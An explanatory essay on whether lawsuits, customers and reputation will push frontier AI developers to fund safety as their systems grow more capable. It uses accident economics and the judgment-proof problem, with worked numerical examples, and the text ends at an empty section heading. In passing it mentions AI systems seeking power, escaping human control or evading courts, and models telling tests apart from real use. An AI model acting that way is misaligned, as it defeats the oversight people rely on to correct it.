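# Whether market pressure and legal liability will make AI developers invest in safety as their systems grow more capable

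## What the question is, and the economics behind it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) invest in safety by spending money, computing power and staff time to make harm from their systems less likely or less severe, and occasionally by holding back a release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that most of this investment remains voluntary, though a few governments have begun to require parts of it. Like any manufacturer, the companies also have reasons to be careful, because injured people sue, disappointed customers leave, and a bad reputation worries investors. Whether these reasons are strong enough is a question in the economics of accidents, and people disagree on the answer partly because they have very different accidents in mind.

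A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer builds it into a product or service. One company can do both. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models are among the most capable today.

### Three claims and three sizes of harm

The hope that ordinary commercial pressure will make AI safe combines three claims. The first is that lawsuits, customers and reputation give developers some reason to invest in safety. The second is that this reason gets stronger as systems become more capable. The third, and most ambitious, is that it extends to catastrophes and human extinction. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, lawsuits might well push a developer to fix a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but do nothing about a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

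How much this pressure affects developers depends on the size of the harm. Harm is compensable if a court can trace it to a company and the company can pay for it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a developer that releases a system without checking how criminals might misuse it. Within months, somebody uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage.

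A company responsible for a catastrophe could not pay for all the harm. For example, a novice might build a biological weapon with a model's help and kill a million people. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

Existential harm is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. It could happen, for instance, if people lost control of AI systems and never regained it. No court could award damages afterwards.

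In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, groups catastrophic and existential harm as "practically non-compensable". A million deaths would bankrupt the company responsible and leave most of the damages unpaid, and some disasters short of extinction would leave no working courts to sue in. The border between compensable and catastrophic harm depends on the wealth and insurance of the company that did the damage, since a billion-dollar judgment could bankrupt a start-up but would hardly affect Google.

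### How a company decides what to spend

The standard economic model of accidents is about fifty years old. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits its basic results to a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown; Steven Shavell himself, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the rest. In the version that suits a company, it chooses an amount x to spend on safety so as to make this sum as small as possible:

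x + p(x)L

Here p(x) is the probability of the harm, which falls as x rises, though each further dollar reduces it by less. L is what the harm would cost the company, including damages, lost customers, a damaged reputation and any other financial loss. The company does best by spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar (−p′(x)L = 1).

If a developer has a 10% chance of causing a harm that would cost it 200 million dollars in damages, its expected damages are 20 million dollars. Suppose spending 5 million on safety would lower the chance to 4%. Expected damages would fall to 8 million, a saving of 12 million, so a company that must pay for the harm will spend the money. If another 5 million would lower the chance only from 4% to 2%, the company will not spend it, because that would save just 4 million.

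| Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of harm | Expected damages ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 4% | 8 | 13 |
| 10 | 2% | 4 | 14 |

Some risk remains at the point where total cost is lowest. In the model, this is also the right outcome for society, because removing more risk would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

The same arithmetic gives the simplest reason to expect safety spending to grow with capability. If a more powerful system does twice the damage, L is 400 million. The second 5 million then saves 8 million in expected damages, so the developer spends it. But this holds only if the extra money still buys as much safety as before. If the more capable system is also harder to make safe, and the second 5 million lowers the chance of harm only from 4% to 3%, it saves 4 million and the developer doesn't spend it, even though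 the potential damage has doubled. The argument also holds only while L rises with the harm, and L stops rising once the damages exceed what the company owns.

The probability p is also hard to estimate for AI. A shipping company can use records of past wrecks, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and Weil told AXRP that people who work on AI safety disagree deeply about how likely they are. A developer acts on its own estimate, so one that sincerely puts p near zero will spend next to nothing on reducing it, however much the law would make it pay.

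If the company does not have to pay for the harm, L is zero and the company spends nothing on preventing it. Harvard's introductory *Law and Economics* gives the example of a person who could install a device that would prevent an injury to a neighbour. The device is worth its cost, but a purely self-interested person who would owe the neighbour nothing for the injury will not buy it. Economists call the neighbour's injury an externality, meaning a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Accident law and a tax on the activity are two ways to move that cost back to the person who decides. Weil thinks lawsuits work well for concentrated harms, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and that a tax may suit harms like pollution, which affect a great many people a little each.

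### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Most accident law rests on negligence, under which a person or company owes damages only for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts therefore need some idea of how much care is reasonable. The best-known formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York Harbor, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the man who should have been there had left 21 hours earlier.

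Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the barge's owner had been careless depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to require a man on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, and the owner had to bear part of the loss from the sinking. For the developer above, B is 5 million dollars, and the precaution cuts the risk of a 200 million dollar harm by six percentage points, which is worth 12 million. Leaving it out would therefore be negligent. The next 5 million would prevent only 4 million of expected harm, so the developer would not be negligent for not spending it.

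Courts seldom make this calculation. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, thinks judges weigh risk against cost roughly, by their sense of what is fair, and that their decisions mostly go in the direction the formula indicates. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so skipping a precaution becomes risky once most frontier developers adopt it. When they wrote, in May 2024, it was still unclear how courts would define reasonable care for a frontier developer.

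Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the simple model, this produces exactly as much caution as negligence does. The strictly liable developer compares total costs of 20, 13 and 14 million dollars and chooses the 13 million option, which includes 5 million spent on safety. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at 5 million, the developer compares costs of 20 million and 5 million and makes the same choice. Careful development still leaves 8 million dollars of expected harm, which the developer bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

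That remainder affects how much of the activity goes on, which is the main point of Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose one more release with the risk described above would earn the developer 10 million dollars before safety costs and damages. Careful development costs 5 million and leaves 8 million of expected harm, so if those earnings are the whole benefit, the release's total costs exceed its benefit by 3 million. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose that 3 million and would drop the plan. A developer liable only for negligence would spend the 5 million on care, owe no damages and go ahead for a profit of 5 million. In a numerical example of Shavell's, it is best for an activity to be carried on twice. People do it twice under strict liability, three times under negligence and four times with no liability. For AI, the amount of activity would include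 how many models a company trains, how widely it releases them and how soon.

Courts could in principle find a company negligent for doing too much of an activity. But they would then have to decide how much an industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts they are competent to do that.

Shavell then makes a more general point, which may be the important one for AI. Negligence gives a company no reason to improve anything that courts leave out of the standard of care. Following the legal scholar Richard Posner, he argues that a firm will invest too little in inventing better precautions if judges do not consider how much it spends on that research. A court can ask whether a developer ran the safety tests that its competitors run, but it can hardly decide whether the developer should have funded the invention of a test that does not yet exist. A strictly liable developer has a reason to want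 better tests because it pays for the accidents that today's tests miss. Keeping a man on a barge required no invention, but AI developers may need new tests, since Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes the existing tests less reliable.

Strict liability can weaken victims' reason to take care. A hospital can make itself harder to hit with a worm by updating its software, for example, but it has less reason to do so if it will be fully compensated for any loss. Courts can fix this by refusing to compensate careless victims. But Shavell proves that no liability rule based on losses and levels of care leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. He advises asking whose activity it is more important to restrain. If the victims are simply going about their lives,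 that favours strict liability.

In practice, courts limit strict liability to a few things, such as explosives and wild animals. They require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects the second requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because few firms develop it and its risks may turn out to be unusually large. They also warn that judges are reluctant to add to the list, and that a manufacturer's strict liability for dangerous objects typically ends once it has sold them.

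Product liability, the body of rules for harm from defective goods, is a third route to damages. It mixes strict and negligence-like standards, though people often describe it as strict, and the mixture varies between American states. As of May 2024, little case law addressed whether software counts as a product. The usual answer seemed to be that it does not, unless it is part of a physical object.

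### Customers and third parties

When a harm falls on a company's customers, prices can put it into the company's L even if the law does not. Shavell's 1980 article gives the example of food poisoning. Diners who know how risky each restaurant is will count the risk as part of the price of the meal, so a restaurant with a dirty kitchen loses business even if nobody can sue. Shavell finds that liability makes no difference in that case, because the market already leads restaurants to take the right amount of care.

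Whether market pressure makes sellers invest in safety depends heavily on what customers know. Suppose diners know how risky restaurants are on average but cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant then cannot charge more for better hygiene, so without liability no restaurant will spend more on it. If diners misjudge even the average risk, they also eat out too much or too little, and only strict liability corrects this, by including the true cost in the price. A contract can sometimes serve the same purpose. Customers who know they cannot judge the risk may insist on a guarantee, which makes the seller strictly liable by agreement. But Shavell adds that customers who underestimate a risk will not want to pay for a guarantee. A bank that licenses an AI model can test it and negotiate over who pays if it fails. Somebody who downloads a chatbot is closer to the diner who cannot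 see the kitchen.

Third parties are in a weaker position than buyers. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-written worm may never have bought anything from the company that trained the model, and so never had a chance to refuse its price or negotiate a contract. Buyers may leave a developer that has hurt strangers, but their own safety gives them no reason to, so making the company pay for such harm falls mainly to the law. Most victims of a catastrophe would also be third parties.

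The law does this imperfectly even for harms that a company could easily afford. Victims sue only when they expect to gain more than they spend. Shavell gives the example of an accident that is certain to happen and does 100 of harm, but would cost the victim 200 to take to court. The victim won't sue, so the injurer has no incentive to spend 1 on a precaution that would reduce the chance of the accident to 1%. Courts also traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so a company that expects always to fall below that threshold doesn't expect to be held liable. AI's role in a harm may be especially hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

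People who accept most of this economics draw four different conclusions from it. Some expect lawsuits, customers and concern for reputation to make companies fund most of the safety work that AI needs, and to fund more of it as the systems grow more capable. Others think these pressures work for harms a company can survive but fail for catastrophes. A third group wants to extend liability until it covers catastrophic risk, for instance through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. A fourth group would rather have governments set safety rules in advance and limit what companies can owe in court.

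## The case that ordinary incentives will pay for safety and grow with capability

Optimists start from the fact that an unreliable AI system is a worse product. The explainer *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* gives the example of a household robot that should put a knife in the dishwasher but stabs its owner instead. The owner or the surviving family can sue the manufacturer, and will buy another brand next time. Over the years, manufacturers learn to build robots that don't stab people, even if none of them cares about safety for its own sake.

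Each failure of a more capable AI system should cost its developer more. More people use the system, so one flaw does damage in many places at once, and they supervise it less. A lawyer can read a letter drafted by a chatbot before sending it, but a company that lets an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) handle its payments may notice a mistake only after the money has gone. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, expect people to rely on more advanced systems in more areas of life, including some where failures do more harm. They add that releasing an unsafe version of a more consequential technology can do more damage to the company as well as to society.

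The cost of repairing a flaw doesn't have to grow with the number of customers. If a flaw costs a developer $10 per customer in refunds and claims, a $5 million repair loses money with 100,000 customers but saves six times its cost with 3 million.

### Who holds the view

People who work on AI safety sometimes call the most hopeful outlook "alignment by default", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. In the strongest version of this view, ordinary training methods will be enough. In a weaker version, those methods may fall short, but companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will solve the remaining problems. The weakest version also relies on familiar government tools, such as liability law and safety standards. The case for ordinary incentives combines the market version with liability law.

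Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, believes something close to the market version of this argument. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes his prediction that many organisations will supply many AI systems, and that law and competition will push each system towards lawful behaviour that customers like. He argues that when a system turns out to have the wrong values, its makers and their customers suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to monitor it and to test it in unusual situations. He grants that competition sometimes leads firms to pollute, or to cheat customers in ways they can't see, but he thinks such cases are rare. His argument works well for a bank whose AI system sends the bank's own money to the wrong account. It works less well when the loss falls on someone who is neither the system's maker nor its customer,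 and much of the dispute is about how often that will happen.

A related argument is that customers and regulators will shape the behaviour of future systems more than the personal morals of AI executives will. Companies that ignore what customers want generally lose to companies that don't, and this pressure already affects commercial chatbots. If capabilities improve gradually, with no sudden arrival of a single "first" general AI, there is no obvious moment at which the pressure would stop. But this is a prediction about which behaviour developers will choose, and it assumes they will be able to give a system whatever behaviour the market demands.

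Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a normal technology whose risks people can manage much as they have managed those of earlier ones. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that safety "is amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and doesn't require extraordinary steps such as a pause. He doesn't expect self-improving AI systems to be an exception. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's reading group summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the pair use aviation and self-driving cars to show that markets can reward safety when it is clear who caused a harm and who is liable for it. They use social media as an example of markets failing to reward safety when this is unclear.

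Askell and her co-authors describe the case sympathetically but don't think it is enough. They argue that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should want to be careful. They add that people in AI companies care what their products do to others, so motives other than profit will rarely push against safety. They also point out that a large accident affecting much of the population will hurt the company's own customers, so the company will take some of the harm into account, though perhaps too little.

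Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from getting to market quickly, yet they don't cut safety to the minimum. A 2019 paper suggests that the most plausible reason is that regulation, industry rules, lawsuits and customers have together made unsafe drugs expensive to sell. An optimist can hope that AI will mature in the same way, though the paper said these incentives appeared weaker for AI than for other industries at the time.

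The law has changed since then, at least in Europe. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the European Union has begun to enforce its AI Act, which lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content properly. From December 2026, a separate EU directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

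The effect of liability on product safety is less certain than the simple model implies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, describes the evidence from other industries as mixed, with greater liability sometimes having little or no effect on product safety. It also describes how competition could produce more safety than the optimists need. When customers can easily switch between similar products, firms may make theirs safer to win business from each other, and can end up spending more on care than is worthwhile for society.

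### Safety work that pays for itself

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the narrower commercial claim that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and that humanity needs the same kind of models to avoid disaster (as summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products, and then found what he calls "synergies" between safety research and sales. Much of Anthropic's research concerns how to make models follow instructions and why they produce the outputs they do, which businesses also want to know.

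Amodei doesn't extend this to all customers. He told Kahn that companies that sell to consumers tend to make money from advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He mentions chatbots that act as "AI girlfriends" as one result. On this account, a developer can respond well to its customers and still build something harmful, if they reward the harmful part.

He has an obvious interest in persuading businesses that a safety-minded company makes better models, but he doesn't claim that the market will be enough. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes his worry at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his admission that Anthropic itself struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. The company also endorsed a California law that requires developers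 of powerful models to disclose what they are doing to avert catastrophes. It would have had little reason to do so if customers already demanded enough safety.

An "alignment tax" is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. An "alignment windfall" is a safety measure that earns the company money soon, say within a year, and should also help with far more advanced AI. A possible example is designing a research assistant for scientists to break a question into steps and show its work. Scientists stake their reputations on the assistant's answers, so this design makes it easier to sell, and it also makes the answers easier to check.

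The best-known example of safety research that turned out to be commercially useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they rate highly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that researchers first developed it for safety, and that it then made chatbots much more helpful. It also makes chatbots less likely to insult their users, which protects the developer's reputation.

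Curbing an AI system's tendency to seek power could make it less valuable. A system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to make complex plans and pursue its goals persistently, and researchers associate these same tendencies with power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect companies to have less incentive to research ways of curbing it, although they think liability for serious accidents could provide some.

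"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, which give a rough idea of what companies choose to fund. Ways of improving human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for 24%. Robustness to unusual inputs made up 13%, and safety evaluations 11%. Only 4% dealt directly with power-seeking. In one paper, researchers built deliberately misbehaving models to study them, and no paper was specifically about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

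This only loosely fits the idea that companies pay for safety research that helps their products. Interpretability came second even though its commercial benefits are indirect, and Anthropic produced most of that work, which may reflect the company's history and values more than the market. The count also excludes unpublished research, such as defences that developers don't want attackers to know about. Still, Delaney and colleagues identify three neglected areas where they don't expect companies' incentives to grow much: models deliberately made to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design, for instance because of a formal proof. They think such work may progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics support it.

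People who write about windfalls, or safety measures that are profitable to adopt, want to find more of them and to change the conditions that determine which measures are profitable. They don't usually claim that every safety measure is a windfall. Public research may help, because a company can only adopt a profitable safety method if it has heard of it. Regulation can turn a measure with a net cost into a windfall by making the unsafe alternative more expensive.

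### Being allowed to release the system

Another argument is that developers must also satisfy people who aren't their customers, because they earn nothing from a system they can't release. If experts thought that a new system had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the press, the developer's own staff and eventually the government would try to stop it. Early in 2020, most people paid little attention to the coronavirus, but within weeks governments had shut down much of ordinary life. The public reaction to very powerful AI may be just as clumsy, but it could still block a release.

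On this reasoning, a company needs to solve alignment to win the race to the most capable AI. Suppose a release would be worth $100 billion, and there is an even chance that the company will be barred from it unless it can show that the system is safe. A convincing demonstration is then worth $50 billion. This incentive doesn't depend on anyone believing that AI could cause human extinction, because businesses would also hesitate to use a system that might break the law. The demonstration may be hard to produce, because current methods rely heavily on people checking what a model does, and a person can't reliably check 100,000 lines of code too complicated to understand.

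For very large harms, this is the most promising form of the optimistic case, because the developer loses money before anything goes wrong. It doesn't depend on a victim suing or a court surviving the harm. But it does require outsiders to recognise the danger in time and to distinguish a safe system from one that only looks safe. The argument is about where developers' interests lie, so one can accept it and still think they are spending far too little on safety today.

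### How much more a developer would spend

These arguments leave open how fast safety spending should rise. We can calculate a rate from the model in which a company minimises x + p(x)L if we make an assumption about how spending x reduces the chance of harm p(x). The two cases below illustrate this with invented numbers and are not estimates for any real developer.

Suppose first that every further 5 million dollars halves the chance of harm:

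p(x) = p₀ exp(−kx)

Here p₀ is the chance of harm with no safety spending, and k measures how quickly spending lowers it. If x is in millions of dollars, halving the chance with each 5 million makes k about 0.139. The last dollar pays for itself when k p₀L exp(−kx) = 1, so the best amount to spend is

x = ln(k p₀L)/k

or nothing at all if k p₀L is below 1. Putting this x back into the model gives an expected loss, p(x)L, of exactly 1/k, or 7.2 million dollars, however large L is. If L rises tenfold, the developer spends another 2.3/k, or 16.6 million. It makes no difference whether L goes from 200 million to 2 billion or from 2 billion to 20 billion.

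Now suppose that safety gets more expensive as the easy fixes run out, so that the developer has to double its total spending to halve the chance of harm:

p(x) = p₀/x

In this version, p₀ is the chance of harm after the first million of spending, and the formula applies only from that point on. The best amount to spend is the square root of p₀L, which is also the remaining expected loss. If L rises tenfold, both rise by a factor of about 3.2.

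With p₀ at 10% in both cases, the results are as follows.

| Cost of the harm to the developer | Spending if each $5 million halves the chance | Chance that remains | Spending if each doubling of spending halves the chance | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $7.4 million | 3.6% | $4.5 million | 2.2% |
| $2 billion | $24.0 million | 0.36% | $14.1 million | 0.71% |
| $20 billion | $40.6 million | 0.036% | $44.7 million | 0.22% |

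So the optimists are right that spending grows with the stakes, as long as the developer bears them, but it grows much more slowly. When L rises a hundredfold, spending rises five and a half times in the case where each 5 million dollars halves the chance, and ten times in the other case. Slower growth isn't necessarily a failure. In the first case, the precautions work so well that the expected loss stays the same. In the second, the expected loss grows from 4.5 million to 44.7 million dollars, and the developer still has no reason to spend more.

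A more capable system may also be more likely to cause harm, because it does more things with less supervision. In the model, this strengthens the incentive to spend on safety. The initial chance of harm, p₀, and the damage, L, appear in the formulas only as a product, so doubling either one has the same effect on spending. The developer spends another 5 million dollars in the model's first case and 41% more in its second. But it has to notice the change, because its expected loss doubles if it keeps spending the same amount.

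The outcome looks worse if more capable systems are harder to make safe. If halving the chance of the 2 billion dollar harm costs 10 million dollars instead of 5 million, the developer spends 37.9 million instead of 24 million, but its expected loss still doubles to 14.4 million. If a halving costs more than about 139 million, the developer spends nothing and accepts an expected loss of 200 million. The model leaves out research into cheaper methods, which a developer in that position would have good reason to fund if it thought the research would succeed.

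### What has to be true

The optimistic case only works if harms can be traced to the developer, appear soon, and fall on people who can sue or take their business elsewhere. The developer must also know how to prevent them. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, if AI-written text makes people trust everything online a little less, as Askell and colleagues suggest it might, no one company is responsible and nobody has lost enough to sue.

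A delay before harm occurs may weaken the incentive to invest in safety more than it seems. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $200 million loss ten years away like a $77 million loss today. If each $5 million spent on safety halves the chance of harm, the company's most profitable level of safety spending falls from $7.4 million to about $500,000.

Fake intimate images can harm people who aren't customers. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the person who asks for the image may be entirely satisfied while the person in it suffers. In the United States, Congress responded with the Take It Down Act, which, according to Axios, makes publishing such images a crime and gives covered platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid report.

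Knowing how to prevent the harm may be the hardest condition to meet. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers grow their models more than they build them, and that making them reliable is very difficult. Human feedback, the most commercially successful safety method, gets harder to use as models start to produce work that people can't judge. Customers can offer to pay for a system that never deceives them, but that won't help much if no one knows how to make one.

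The household robot example also depends on AI systems remaining subject to the law. Lawsuits can't restrain a system that evades or destroys the courts. Partly for this reason, many people who find the case convincing apply it only to harm short of existential catastrophe.

They expect different things to deal with the rest. Hanson thinks change will be mostly gradual, which would give makers and customers time to find mistakes while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather treat safety as a continuing process of finding and fixing particular weaknesses, as in cybersecurity, than plan around catastrophes they consider speculative. Others rely on governments to step in once the danger is plain, or on AI executives' own wish to stay alive. That wish is real, but an executive who weighs only his own life leaves out the other eight billion people who could die. Many also hope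 that the methods companies develop to stop everyday failures will prevent the worst ones.

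## The case that these incentives stop short of catastrophe

The optimistic case relies on L, the developer's loss from a harm, growing as AI systems become able to do more damage, but a company can't lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects people and companies that might cause more harm than they could pay for, whom lawyers call judgment-proof. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything in both.

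If the company's assets are A, the sum it tries to make as small as possible becomes

x + p(x) min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. Safety spending rises with L until L reaches A, and then it stops rising. A company with very few assets spends nothing at all.

### A $5 trillion harm

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $10 billion. Expected damage would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion, so the precaution would be worth its cost to society. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall only from $10 billion to $5 billion. That saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so the company would be better off financially without it.

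The company also has no reason to make a disaster smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on a way to shut down a runaway system early, which would limit the damage to $2 trillion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, this is worth $30 billion to the potential victims and nothing to the company.

Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the company risks only its $100 million, so it may build a plant it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely. Similarly, the AI developer would treat $50 billion of expected harm from a release as $10 billion. It would also have little reason to buy insurance, because four-fifths of the premium for $5 trillion of cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall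 on its victims. This is one reason economists have studied making such insurance compulsory, as Shavell (2005) did in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

Even Dean Ball, a policy writer who worries that governments will overreact to AI, has made nearly the same argument about Anthropic. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes him imagining a $5 trillion cyberattack carried out with one of the company's models, at a time when the company was worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if doing so costs them money today. His *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) adds that markets and liability often deal badly with rare catastrophes and that this is a classic case for deliberate regulation.

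Baker thinks "little incentive" goes too far. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million. Baker assumes the company would go bankrupt after losing $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, and calculates that it would take only $40 million of the expected loss into account. That figure is probably too low, because even if victims could collect only $400 billion, shareholders would lose the company's full $800 billion value. Their expected loss would then be $80 million, which is still less than a sixth of society's.

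Baker then assumes that each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. His figures imply that roughly every $6 million halves the chance of the attack. With his $400 billion limit, the company would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. The shortfall is only about $22 million, but it makes the attack twelve and a half times as likely as it would be at the higher amount. Whenever a fixed amount of spending halves the risk, as in this model, the remaining risk is too high by a factor of L/A. If the developer instead has to double its spending to halve the risk, the remaining risk is too high by a factor of the square root of L/A, which is about three and a half in Baker's example.

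### Negligence

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because taking reasonable care removes a company's expected loss instead of only reducing it.

The $10 billion precaution passes Learned Hand's test because it prevents $25 billion of expected harm. If courts require the precaution, the company compares its $10 billion cost with everything the company would expect to lose by leaving it out.

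| What the company is worth | Saved by taking the precaution under strict liability | Saved by taking the precaution under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |
| $3 trillion | $15 billion | $30 billion |

A company worth $1.5 trillion would therefore spend the $10 billion under negligence but not under strict liability. One worth $100 billion wouldn't spend it under either rule.

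Other economists have disputed Shavell's ranking. His model treats care as effort, but a company's care costs money, which comes out of the same assets that would pay the damages. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability then produces more care than negligence does. Subtracting the $10 billion from the company's assets hardly changes the figures in the table, but safety spending could matter more for a company that spends much of its assets on it.

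Negligence also loses its advantage for any precaution that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as one that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether richer companies solve the problem

AI developers are getting richer quickly, which raises A. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, about a fifth more than the figure Ball used. Under strict liability, the $10 billion precaution pays for itself once a company is worth $2 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, first reached that value in 2024.

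For many terrible events, then, the largest developers are not judgment-proof. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage. A company worth $965 billion that expected to pay for an AI-caused disaster of that size would have reason to consider the full cost. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) use a larger comparison, the COVID-19 pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The same company would have reason to consider only 6% of a loss that large.

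Rising valuations therefore help only if they rise faster than the damage AI systems could do. If both grow tenfold, the company still takes the same fraction of the harm into account. A valuation is also mostly a forecast of future profits, which a disaster would wipe out. That would leave much less money for the victims, though shareholders would still have just as much reason to avoid the disaster.

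The largest developer's wealth does not make the others careful either. If a start-up can train a dangerous model a year or two after Google does, much of the risk may come from the start-up, which has far less to lose. A rich company might also try to put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, so that lawsuits could reach only those assets.

### Evidence from other industries

Companies in other industries seem to have done something like this. In a 1990 article, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries with different levels of worker exposure to carcinogens. Cancer can appear decades after exposure, and a small firm may have closed by then. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to escape liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and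 1980. This is only indirect evidence about safety, because they counted firms rather than people harmed, and industries can gain small firms for other reasons.

Judson Boomhower's 2019 article *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* gives more direct evidence about safety. Texas had many small oil and gas producers that could go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up their wells. The state then strengthened its requirement that producers post a bond, a financial guarantee it could use if they failed to clean up. Boomhower found that small producers cut their output and their environmental records improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The lower output and better records among small producers both fit Shavell's theory, which predicts that judgment-proof firms will do too much of a risky activity and take too little care.

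Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a change in the opposite direction in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, so Akey and Appel could compare plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents didn't. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9% in the first group, seemingly because of lower investment in pollution control rather than changes in production.

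The studies of Texas and the Supreme Court decision are the more convincing ones, because each compares companies before and after a change in what they could lose. But an effect of 5 to 9% is fairly small. The protected companies didn't stop controlling pollution, perhaps because environmental regulators could still punish them. Applying these results to engineered pandemics is also a large extrapolation from leaking wells. Pollution happens often enough for economists to count it, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

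### Owners and managers

A company's managers and owners may worry about disasters even less than its total assets suggest, because shareholders have limited liability and can lose only what they invested. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into an AI start-up that will probably fail but might grow a hundredfold in value. She loses the same $10 million whether it simply fails or causes a catastrophe.

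Managers whose pay includes stock options are in a similar position, because they gain when the share price rises and owe nothing when it collapses. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose from a gamble. Akey and Appel's results fit this reasoning, since the effect on pollution varied with how close companies were to insolvency and how they paid their executives.

Some owners have reasons to be more careful than the company's own financial interest would justify. A founder may have nearly all of his wealth in the company, and a pension fund may own shares in thousands of other companies that a $5 trillion disaster would damage. A fund with 1% of its money in the AI developer should care much more about the other 99%. But it would have to notice the risk and get the developer's managers to act on it.

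### Harm that never reaches a court

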